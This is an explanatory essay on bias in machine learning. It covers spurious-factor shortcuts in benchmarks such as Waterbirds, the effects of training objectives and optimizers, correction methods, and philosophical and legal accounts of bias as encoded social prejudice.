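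### How the amount of data changes the preferred factor

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks choose between factors as if they were compressing the training labels. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the pictures. One could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its errors. The total length of the message, in bits, is

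total cost = cost of the rule + N × average cost of correction per example

where N is the number of examples. The cost of the rule is fixed, so a simple but inaccurate rule is cheapest for small N, and a complex but accurate one for large N.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and a perfect rule for recognising the animals takes 1,000. If the background is right 95 percent of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per picture. After about 3,100 pictures, the corrections exceed the 900-bit difference between the rules, and the perfect rule gives the shorter total description. If the background is right 99 percent of the time, the corrections take only 0.08 bits per picture, and the switch comes at about 11,000 pictures. The stronger the skew, the more data the learner needs before it drops the shortcut.

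Marty and colleagues tested this account by training small networks on a variant of the coloured-digit task described earlier. In one experiment, the digit's shape determined the label, and its colour agreed with the label 75 percent of the time. The networks relied on colour when they were trained on few examples and on shape when they were trained on more, as the theory predicts.

In a second experiment, more data made the networks less robust. The researchers switched 15 percent of the labels, so shape alone could give at most 85 percent accuracy. They divided the images into two equal environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also carried a small watermark, one of 50 patterns used only in its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label perfectly from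 the colour. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with a large amount they switched to the watermarks, which would fail in any new environment.

Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong support within a narrow setting, since Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple images, and their theory covers rules that each use a separate factor. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the network, because they estimate it from how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn a rule. The theory can therefore predict when a network will switch between factors only after someone has measured how easily it learns each one.

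The common advice to collect more data may not solve this problem if the new data come from the same skewed source. More pictures may stop a model from relying on a crude shortcut, such as colour, but they may also lead it to learn subtle marks of the source, such as the traces that a particular scanner leaves on its images.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study this kind of reliance under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training data, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. The study reports 4,795 training pictures, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and *SwordBench* (2026) reports 1,057 waterbirds on water.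 The sizes of the two landbird groups can be calculated from the 95 percent split.

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | about 3,498 | about 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Of the two rare combinations, waterbirds on land are harder to classify than landbirds on water, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. In the training data, the odds that a bird on land is a landbird are about 62 to 1, while the odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are about 6 to 1. The background is therefore much stronger evidence against the correct label for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on water.

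In the test data, half of each kind of bird appeared on each background. The researchers measured accuracy separately for the four groups and reported the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy, along with an average weighted to match the proportions of the training data. A network trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3 percent but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent.

The same network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had enough capacity to memorise the exceptions without learning what they had in common. When Sagawa and colleagues limited memorisation, the network's reliance on the background became clearer. A strong penalty on large weights reduced worst-group accuracy to 21.3 percent. Stopping after a single pass through the data reduced it to 6.7 percent, with an average accuracy of 93.8 percent. A rule that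 used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of 0 percent and an average of 95 percent, so the early-stopped network was close to such a rule. This fits the theory that networks learn the easy factor first.

The same pattern appeared with the CelebA portraits as with the pasted birds. A network that predicted hair colour had an average accuracy of 94.8 percent but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training pictures, about 25 times as many as the waterbirds on land. That was still under 1 percent of the data, so a rare combination can remain a problem even when it has more than a thousand examples.

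Later experiments varied the skew, which gives more direct evidence that it causes models to rely on the spurious factor. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.9 percent with the rare combinations in the training data and 33.4 percent without them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) started from CLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of captioned images. Before any training on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 47.2 percent. Training on Waterbirds raised this to 73.9 percent when the background matched the bird in 95 percent of the pictures, but lowered it to 18.7 percent when the background matched in all of them.

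The skew in Waterbirds cannot explain the starting figure of 47.2 percent, because the model had not yet been trained on those pictures. It may have learned to associate waterbirds with water in its earlier training, but it may also have matched the word "waterbird" poorly to some species.

Standard training still does badly on Waterbirds, but how badly depends on the set-up. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 51.0 percent with a deliberately simple procedure, compared with 72.6 percent in earlier published work. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a simple classifier that used the features of an existing image network correctly classified 97.3 percent of landbirds on land and 56.5 percent of waterbirds on land. Fazla and Hashemi reached 81.2 percent with standard training that gave both kinds of bird equal weight. A single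 worst-group figure therefore reflects the training procedure as much as the data.

Methods that correct for the rare groups now reach about 92 percent. Fazla and Hashemi report 91.9 percent from standard training on a selected tenth of the pictures. The training data therefore contain enough information to recognise the birds, but standard training does not make full use of it. The failing networks may already contain some of that information. *HSFM* (2026) builds on earlier observations that a network's internal features can remain informative when its predictions for rare groups are poor, and it adjusts only the final step that turns those features into a prediction.

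Labelling errors also limit what a Waterbirds score can show. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that the original program searched species names for "tern" and also matched "Western", so it labelled two landbirds, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, as waterbirds. Two species out of about 45 cannot explain a worst-group accuracy of 60 percent, but a model that classified every bird correctly would lose a few points because of these errors. That loss is larger than the gap between many of the leading methods.

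## Does bias come only from the data?

Skewed data can lead a model to learn a shortcut, but people also choose which errors the model should minimise, how to train it and what to use it for. In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about whether these choices can also cause bias. The argument began when a tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man.

### The dispute over the Obama photograph

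Researchers at Duke University developed the tool, PULSE. It takes a low-resolution picture of a face and produces a sharp face that would match the picture if shrunk. Many different faces shrink to the same low-resolution picture, so PULSE cannot recover the original. Instead it searches for a match among the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave white features to Asian women.

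Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, said that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed a training collection of mainly white faces, and predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, replied: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) also quotes a 2020 talk in which Gebru said that many people now understood the need for diverse datasets but that their understanding had stopped there, and that they could not ignore "social and structural problems".

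LeCun's and Gebru's positions were closer than the tone of their exchange suggested. According to a chronicle of the dispute in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, LeCun pointed out that his original comment did not include the word "only". He then listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it minimises and the way people deploy it. He still claimed that data are now the primary source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. Gebru was talking about harms, some of which would remain even if the data were perfectly representative.

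There is good evidence that the data mattered in this case. The PULSE team added a note to its paper saying that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. The team cited a study in which 72.6 percent of generated faces were white and 10.1 percent were Black.

Those proportions do not fully determine what a tool returns. Suppose a blurred picture gave no clue to a person's ethnicity. A tool that chose at random among the generated faces would return a white face about 73 percent of the time, while one that always chose the most common kind would return a white face every time. An informal test suggests that the search affected PULSE's results. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann used StyleGAN to get more non-white faces from the same blurred photograph by starting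 the search from different random points. One photograph cannot show how much of the problem came from the search, but it shows that the result could change without new training data.

### Where bias is located and who is responsible

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Stinson (2022) argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. The title is a slogan from a protest by British students against computer-adjusted grades. Stinson thinks part of the disagreement comes from the word "algorithm". The idea of a biased algorithm sounds absurd if the word means pure mathematics, but almost everyone agrees that an algorithm can be biased if the word means a whole system in its social setting, such as a police force's use of face recognition. Stinson uses an intermediate meaning common in computer science, a set of rules for performing a specific task.

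Stinson also separates where a bias enters from how responsible anyone is for it. Bias can enter when people choose a problem, collect data, design an algorithm, build a model or put it to use. For example, a study that tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces was biased in its choice of problem, because convictions also reflect whom the police and courts suspect. Responsibility ranges from deliberate discrimination through negligence to accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so a dataset or model can be biased even if the people who made it were careful and meant well.

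This distinction answers one of the objections to LeCun. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist quoted in The Gradient, complained that blaming the data moves responsibility away from the designer. But a designer who chose a skewed dataset could still be responsible for the result, even if all the bias came from the data.

To show that bias can arise without faulty data, Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes for the 2020–21 school year. The boards sorted the children alphabetically by surname but could not hire enough teachers in time, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson calculated from US census data that 6.8 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of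 white people.

The list of names was complete and correct, so the data didn't need repair. As Stinson remarks, changing the
data would have meant "forcing new last names on people". The boards could instead have changed the rule and assigned the children by lottery. Just as many children would have waited, but their surnames would not have affected who did.

A defender of algorithms can reply that alphabetical order is biased only relative to a task and a population. Stinson's own examples support this. Alphabetical queues at a conference desk are fair if they all move at the same speed. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian, but their desks, lighting and paper were as good as everyone else's. Alphabetical order would also have been harmless in Toronto if there had been enough teachers, or if surnames had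 been spread evenly across ethnic groups.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the bias is in the data instead. Data are also skewed only relative to a target population, as with the X-ray collections that contain few children. If this dependence on use meant that algorithms could not be biased, datasets could not be biased either. Stinson also defines an algorithm as rules for a specific task, so the task is already part of the algorithm being judged.

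A better objection to the Toronto example is that nobody trained a model, whereas LeCun was talking about machine learning. Stinson therefore also discusses the grades that caused the student protests. When Britain cancelled its 2020 school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The model kept each school's results close to its historical record. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, no one there could receive it, however good their work was. On average, pupils at private schools gained and pupils at state schools in poor areas lost. The data included every school's past results, so Stinson locates the bias in the model's strict use of them. A school's record may predict its overall results well, but the model was used to grade individual pupils.

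The objective can also disadvantage a group even when the data contain no errors. Stinson cites a study of k-means, a standard method that divides data points into k clusters by placing k centres as close to the points as possible overall. If there is one large, spread-out group and a small group far away, two centres can both end up in the large group. Similarly, suppose a planner must place two clinics along a road where 500 people live at kilometre 0, 500 at kilometre 20 and 10 at kilometre 50. With a clinic in each of the two larger places, the 10 villagers travel 30 kilometres each, a total of 300. If one clinic goes to the village and the other has to serve both towns, the total is 10,000. A rule that minimises total travel therefore leaves out the village, and a more accurate census would not change this. Whether that is unfair depends on what the planner owes the villagers.

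### The same data can produce different models

These cases show that a procedure can be unfair without skewed data. When the data are skewed, training choices such as the measure of error may also affect how strongly a model relies on a spurious factor. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in The Gradient's chronicle, argued that even a system trained on the whole American population would produce different proportions of white faces depending on whether it minimised squared or absolute error.

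Changing how error is measured can change a model's guess even when the data stay the same. Suppose a model must make one guess for a population in which 80 percent of people have the value 0 and 20 percent have the value 1. The guess with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.2. The guess with the lowest absolute error is the median, 0, which does not reflect the minority at all. El Mhamdi expected absolute error to produce more Black faces, but here it favours the majority, so the direction of the effect can depend on the problem.

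The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, also affects bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the long-established stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer used for the language model DeepSeek-V4. At each step, an optimizer calculates a table of changes to the weights, which can be split into independent directions of different sizes. SGD keeps those sizes, so it learns strong patterns first, while Muon makes them roughly equal, so it learns strong and weak patterns together.

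The theory behind this covers simple linear networks and a simplified Muon. Take two patterns with strengths s of 4 and 1. With gradient descent, the time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, so the weak pattern takes four times as long as the strong one. With the simplified Muon, the learned strength after time t is

min(t², s)

At t = 1, the network has learned both patterns to a strength of 1, which is all of the weak pattern but only a quarter of the strong one.

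The researchers tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training picture, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify it. They then tested the networks on pictures where the pixel didn't match the shape, such as a 7 with the pixel for a 6. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had detected both clues, since a simple classifier could read either one from their internal features, but they gave the clues different weights.

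SGD did worse than Muon in some versions of the experiment. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and SGD relied on it more than Muon did. The same happened when only 90 or 95 percent of the training pictures contained the pixel. Simplicity bias can therefore protect against a weak spurious factor and make a strong one more harmful.

Networks trained on identical data relied on the pixel to different degrees, so the skew in the data cannot be the whole explanation. The data still played an essential part, since the pixel was useful only because the researchers had made it match the digit. The networks were small and the pictures artificial, so the results don't show which optimizer is safer for a large model.

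### Does repairing the data remove the bias?

LeCun suggested equalising how often each category appears during training. The effect depends on which categories are equalised. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 animal pictures already showed cows and half showed camels, so equalising the labels would change nothing. The developer has to equalise the four combinations of animal and background, two of which have 475 pictures each and two of which have 25.

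One way is rebalancing, which here means keeping 25 pictures of each combination and discarding the other 900. The background then no longer predicts the animal, so the best rule uses shape. Reweighting keeps all the pictures and counts each rare one 19 times, which has the same effect on an ideal learner. But a large network can memorise the 50 rare pictures, and once its error on them is close to zero, multiplying that error by 19 makes almost no difference.

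Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the objective. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group g the model f currently does worst on:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f)

In the animal example, ordinary training selects the background rule because that rule makes fewer errors overall. But it gets every rare picture wrong, while the shape rule gets only 10 percent wrong in every group. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst group, so it selects the shape rule even though the collection is just as skewed. In practice, it gradually gives more weight to groups with high errors, and it needs strong limits on memorisation to work well.

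Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, retrains only the network's last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into a prediction. The idea is that a biased network has often learned to detect the right features but gives them too little weight, so a small balanced set of pictures may be enough to correct the weights.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared these two methods with three others that analyse what a network responds to. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious factor and removes that direction. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each picture until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too.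 If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

The study used five collections of images:

- artificial squares, where the task was to judge a square's brightness and the spurious factor was the brightness of the background
- celebrity portraits labelled as smiling or not, with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling faces
- celebrity portraits labelled as blond or not, with sex as the spurious factor
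- tissue samples with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images differed in colour
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious factor

The researchers made one version of the follicle collection and two versions of each of the others, for nine tests in all. They deliberately made the problem hard. Apart from the follicles, each version had 800 training images, with only 8 in each rare group. The table gives the mean results over the nine tests when the methods had correct group labels. "Average accuracy" is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

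| Method | What it needs to know | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing further | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | The groups of enough images to form a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | The group of every training and validation image | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Which images in a representative sample have the spurious factor | 75.2% | 47.9% |
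| RR-ClArC | The same as P-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | An unbiased teacher's judgement of altered images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five methods helped on average, but only P-ClArC raised both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy in all nine tests, sometimes by less than one percentage point. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine. But in one version of the cancer data, it did not change average accuracy, which stayed at 75.4 percent, and it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. DFR, which was weakest overall, had the best average accuracy in that test, at 81.8 percent.

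The ranking deserves some caution, partly because Bender helped to create CFKD. Its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, used as a substitute for a human expert. DFR normally works best with images the network has not seen, but here it mostly had 32 images from the original training set. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was little left to learn. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had finished ordinary training, although developers normally use it from the start. They acknowledge that DFR and Group DRO have done well in earlier studies with hundreds of images in the rare groups.

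A more general obstacle is that four of the five methods require someone to have already identified the spurious factor and labelled images for it. The researchers tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, a technique that groups images by which regions influenced the network's prediction. SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine tests. On the follicle images, the less accurate labels reduced RR-ClArC's average accuracy from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below the uncorrected network's 72.5 percent.

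SpRAy's failures also revealed unplanned factors. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of sex, which suggests that background colour was also correlated with hair colour. In one version of the cancer data, a black bar covered part of some images, but only images of healthy tissue. Balancing the data for sex or hospital might not have removed these correlations.

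Even choosing the best corrected model was difficult, because most of the validation sets the researchers used to choose it had only two images in each rare group. A model's accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so a lucky guess can make a poor model look good.

Some methods replace labels with assumptions about how networks learn. Fazla and Hashemi first train a model that concentrates on the examples that are easiest to learn, so that it learns the spurious factor. They then train a second model to account for what the first missed, and use both to select a more balanced set of images. The method worked well on Waterbirds, where the background is easier to learn than the bird, but it could select the wrong images if the spurious factor were harder to learn than the genuine one.

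LeCun was therefore right that better data can remove the advantage a model gets from a particular shortcut. This requires people to know the factor behind the shortcut, or guess it correctly, and to have enough examples of the rare combinations of factor and label.

### What the definition leaves out

Under the spurious-factor definition, a biased model has learned to rely on a spurious factor "from skewed training data". Skewed data explains why a shortcut was available, but not how strongly the model came to rely on it. The networks trained with SGD and Muon had equally skewed data, yet one relied on the pixel more than the other. Inspecting the data would have revealed the risk in both cases, but only testing each network could show how much it relied on the pixel. A fuller account would also mention the objective, the optimizer and any correction method.

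The phrase also leaves open who should fix the problem, even though the definition mentions only the data. Suppose a hospital buys a model that a company trained on a skewed public collection. The collection's creators could reduce the harm by adding the missing patients, the company by training for the worst group, and the hospital by using the model only for patients like those in the collection.

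Finally, a definition of bias that requires skewed data excludes some of the disputed cases. Toronto's alphabetical rule involved no training, and the British grading model used the complete record of past results. People who call these procedures biased object to how they treat particular groups, so they need a definition that doesn't depend on a faulty sample.

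## What does it mean to define bias as encoded social prejudice?

Under the social definition, a model can be biased even when its data are accurate, because it can learn prejudice or injustice that exists in the world. The Toronto school boards worked from a correct list of names, and the British grading model used every school's real results, so if these procedures were biased, the fault was not a mismatch between the data and the world.

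### Accurate data about an unjust world

Mitchell and colleagues observe that researchers use "biased data" loosely for two problems. The first, statistical bias, is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, and includes the selective labels and measurement errors described earlier. The second, societal bias, consists of objectionable social structures reflected in the data, and even representative, accurate data can contain it.

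Arrest records often contain both statistical and societal bias, because the uneven policing that distorts them, as in the earlier example of two districts, may itself be unjust. Mitchell and colleagues then suppose that we could measure crime perfectly. This would remove statistical bias from the data but leave societal bias, because crime rates reflect it, "including how crime is defined".

This could happen in at least two ways. Suppose drinking in public is an offence. People in a district of small flats drink in the street, while people in a richer district drink just as much in their gardens. A perfect record of offences would show more crime in the first district, but a developer could avoid the difference by training the model to predict only violent crime. Now suppose employers refuse to hire members of a minority, and some of those who cannot find work steal. The higher rate of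 theft is real, and better measurement would not remove it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that addressing societal bias may require changes to data collection, or may have no technical solution.

Mitchell and colleagues object to unjust structures in data when a policy encodes them, so the problem with a correct record lies in how people use it. A historian studying unemployment and theft needs the correct figures, and would be misled by a version adjusted to look fairer. A correct prediction that a defendant will miss a court date could lead a judge to detain that person, but it could also lead the court to send a reminder or pay for transport or childcare.

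One weakness in their wording is the claim that encoding such structures in a policy runs counter to "the decision-maker's goals". An accurate record of poverty may not conflict with any goal of a bank that cares only about profit, yet the bank's critics would still want to call its model biased. Those critics need a standard that doesn't depend on the bank's goals.

Lawmakers sometimes apply such a standard. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, even though an older bankruptcy might still help predict repayment. Mitchell and colleagues treat rules like this as decisions about how a person ought to be judged, which have little to do with whether the measurement is accurate.

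### From prejudiced designers to accurate records

The social definition of bias predates current machine learning methods. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three types of bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and can enter a system through a designer's own prejudice or the wider culture. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every flight at once. Emergent bias appears after the system is in use, for example because its users differ from the people its designers expected.

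The social definition grew out of the first category. Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrated unfairness with an automated credit adviser. It is not biased if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, because a lender has good reason to avoid them, but it is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, which are irrelevant to credit. A harder case falls between these two, when a lender relies on a relevant record that is poor because of discrimination elsewhere.

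Barocas and Selbst (2016) brought that case into the discussion of American discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They argue that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers and that data may reflect biases widespread in society. Some of the useful patterns that algorithms find, they write, are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives examples from hiring. If an employer has always rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to do the same. If managers have underrated disabled staff, a model trained on their ratings will learn to predict that disabled people perform worse. In these cases the labels misrepresent people's ability, so a statistician could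 also call the fault measurement error.

A footnote to the testimony describes a case that fits only the social definition. A workplace may be hostile to a group but assess everyone by the same formal standard, so that its records are correct but the hostility has affected the performance they record. Suppose that 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women in a hostile sales office meet their targets, and that 60 percent of both would do so in a friendly one. A model that predicts a lower chance of success for women is right about this office. One cannot tell from the office's records alone how the women would perform if the employer made it friendly. Barocas and Selbst therefore recommend remedies outside the model, such as more training and a more welcoming workplace.

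Proxies raise a similar problem. A proxy is a factor that stands in for another, as an address can for race in a segregated city. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It left this factor out because of the possible link with race, while other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a useful factor must correlate with a protected group before an employer should worry.

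Barocas and Selbst sort discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". The distinction matters under Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination. A practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended that, but an employer can defend it as a business necessity if it predicts job performance. On their reading, the law would seem to permit a predictive model unless someone has a practical way to show that its correlations are spurious. A plaintiff who can show that the data are faulty therefore has an argument that isn't available to someone challenging an accurate but unjust pattern. Showing that the data are faulty may still be difficult, because a model can score well on standard tests when the test data contain the same prejudice as the training data.

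### Who is harmed, and how?

Calling a pattern prejudiced or unjust is a judgement about harm, which researchers often leave unstated. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language. It compared the harm each paper gave as its motive with the harm its technique measured or reduced. Allocational harms are unfair distributions of resources or opportunities, such as loans and jobs. Representational harms occur when a system stereotypes or demeans a group, or fails to recognise that it exists. The table omits a separate row for 20 surveys and frameworks, and a paper could count in several rows.

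| Type of concern | Papers that gave it as a motive | Papers whose technique addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotypes about a group | 50 | 58 |
| Other harm through representation | 52 | 43 |
| Suspect correlations with language linked to a group | 47 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 23 | 0 |

The first row shows the largest gap. Many papers studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words, and warned that stereotypes in them could later distort the screening of job applications, but seldom measured whether this happened. The fourth row is closest to the spurious-factor definition, since researchers can object that a model's output varies with a word like "gay" without saying whom this hurts. Blodgett and colleagues found that 32 percent of the papers had no apparent normative concern behind them and often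 treated bias as a matter of performance.

Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. Their main example is African-American English, a variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Programs that score posts for offensiveness give higher scores to posts with features of this variety. The difference in scores does not by itself explain the harm, but two of the papers on the subject do. Readers may come to think worse of the variety, platforms may delete more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Blodgett and colleagues would add the history behind these effects, in which schools, landlords and courts have penalised people for speaking this way.

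Their statement that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process" should be read as applying to social bias, because they discarded papers that used the word in other senses, including inductive bias, before they began. *Justice After Identity* (2026) goes further and says that every allegation of bias "ultimately invokes some conception of justice". That is correct for the social definition, which people with a different conception of justice can therefore dispute. It is too broad for bias in general, since a meteorologist can show that a forecaster overstates the chance of rain without any theory of justice.

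Solon Barocas co-wrote the two works with Selbst, the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so these sources also support one another less than four independent ones would. Their agreement shows how a particular group of researchers developed the idea.

### How accurate predictions can preserve inequality

The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that developers usually build systems that preserve the existing social order. He calls this tendency conservative, without meaning any party or set of traditional values. He thinks parts of the existing order are worth keeping, but he objects that developers treat preservation as the neutral default and so never consider the changes it rules out.

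Zajko sees the Obama photograph dispute as an example of this narrowness. Like Charles Isbell, he notes that developers can deflect responsibility by blaming the data. He also argues that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. A police force could use a perfectly accurate tool to do unjust things more efficiently.

In lending, a correct prediction could preserve inequality. Suppose a bank refuses a family a mortgage because it correctly predicts a higher risk of default. The family buys no home, so the children have less wealth to draw on when they apply for loans themselves. The children then also have a higher risk of default, and a model trained on the next generation's records will learn this pattern.

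Whether lending to the family would have broken this cycle is a factual question. A loan can help a borrower build wealth if they repay it, but a borrower who defaults can lose their home and damage their credit rating. If the bank's predictions are right, approving both groups at the same rate would probably lead to more defaults in the poorer group. Zajko establishes that accuracy alone doesn't justify a policy, but anyone proposing a different one still has to show that it would do better.

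In his doctoral thesis in computer science, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) also warns that a model can be highly accurate on average while discriminating against particular groups. One of his examples is a credit model that refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its data reflect redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Unlike in the mortgage example, the model's predictions are wrong, because these applicants would have repaid. As in the Waterbirds experiment, high average accuracy can hide such errors in a small group.

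The word "structural" in Ferrara's title refers to relations between people or places, in networks and rankings, and covers more than unjust institutions. A route planner that improves traffic flow across a city may send pedestrians away from certain neighbourhoods and ruin the shops there. This can happen without anyone having been prejudiced. The social definition would count it as bias only if the network reflected an earlier injustice, such as a road planners had used to cut off a poor district. Ferrara thinks networks often do reflect historical constraints and social divisions.

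### The Bank Loan case

Suppose a bank's algorithm approves loans less often for members of an ethnic minority, group B, than for members of the majority. The difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on these measures because they have suffered discrimination in education, housing and work. They are in fact less likely to repay. The bank's decisions add to the racial gap in wealth.

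This is the Bank Loan case from *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), a philosophical paper in the journal *Bioethics*. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. It is unbiased under the spurious-factor definition if the training data were representative, because income and credit history do predict repayment. It is still biased under the social definition, because it carries discrimination from schools and workplaces into lending.

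A statistical test would not resolve this disagreement. Ferrara proposes checking whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for factors relevant to the task. This kind of check would find no remaining dependence in Bank Loan, but only by treating income and education as legitimate grounds for a decision, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The paper's objection to the social definition starts from how people use the word "bias". In law, official guidelines or activism, calling an algorithm biased means demanding that someone repair it, restrict its use or compensate its victims. Such demands are an exercise of power, and according to the paper, we may make them only if nobody could reasonably disagree, since otherwise we would be pushing other people around. The same principle explains why it is wrong to demand that others keep the Sabbath. The principle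 does not apply to a seminar discussion, or to a chief executive who decides that the company's own algorithm is too biased to release.

The paper counts a disagreement as reasonable only if it would survive between two people who reason flawlessly and have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives. The paper argues that disagreement about some vaccine mandates fails this test because opponents have made a mistake or lack some crucial evidence. Disagreement about distributive justice can pass it. Egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. Sufficientarians care mainly about whether everyone has enough, and libertarians about whether anyone used force, theft or deception. Common definitions of algorithmic bias refer to "inequities" or "disproportionately adverse" effects, so they tend to assume that the egalitarians are right.

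In a medical example, doctors' trained assistants detect 90 percent of the cases of a serious eye disease among diabetic patients who attend screening. An algorithm would detect 97 percent of cases in ethnic group M and 100 percent in everyone else, which would help both groups but create a gap between them. Strict egalitarians would forbid its use, while a sufficientarian could see nothing wrong with it, so the paper concludes that we should not attribute bias to it. If the algorithm detected only 89 percent of cases in group M, those patients would get worse care than they do now, and the paper argues that using it on everyone would be wrong under every reasonable theory.

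Common definitions also rest on the assumption that it is wrong to contribute to an unjust situation, and the paper disputes this too. Taylor Swift may widen inequalities that come partly from racism and other prejudices by selling tickets, but it is hard to believe that she wrongs anyone by doing so. In a variant of the eye example, members of M make up at least 20 percent of diabetics but only 7.3 percent of referrals to specialists, because discrimination has left many of them in insecure work and unable to afford time off for screening. For every 1,000 referrals made without the algorithm, 73 are of members of M and 927 are of other patients. With the algorithm, there would be about 79 referrals of members of M and 1,030 of other patients, which would lower M's share to 7.1 percent. A clinic that used it would worsen the disparity while finding more members of M who need treatment.

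The paper proposes its own definition. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others
- its use violates distributive justice by the most permissive of the reasonable standards
- nobody can reasonably deny that its users caused this violation by shirking their responsibilities

### Does the proposal settle the case?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* never returns to Bank Loan, so readers must apply its definition to the case themselves. The first condition seems to settle it. If the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, it is not biased, and the other two conditions are irrelevant. But then the argument about public justification would have no effect on the verdict, because the accuracy condition comes from the ordinary descriptive account of bias that the paper began with. A defender of the social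 definition rejects that condition from the start.

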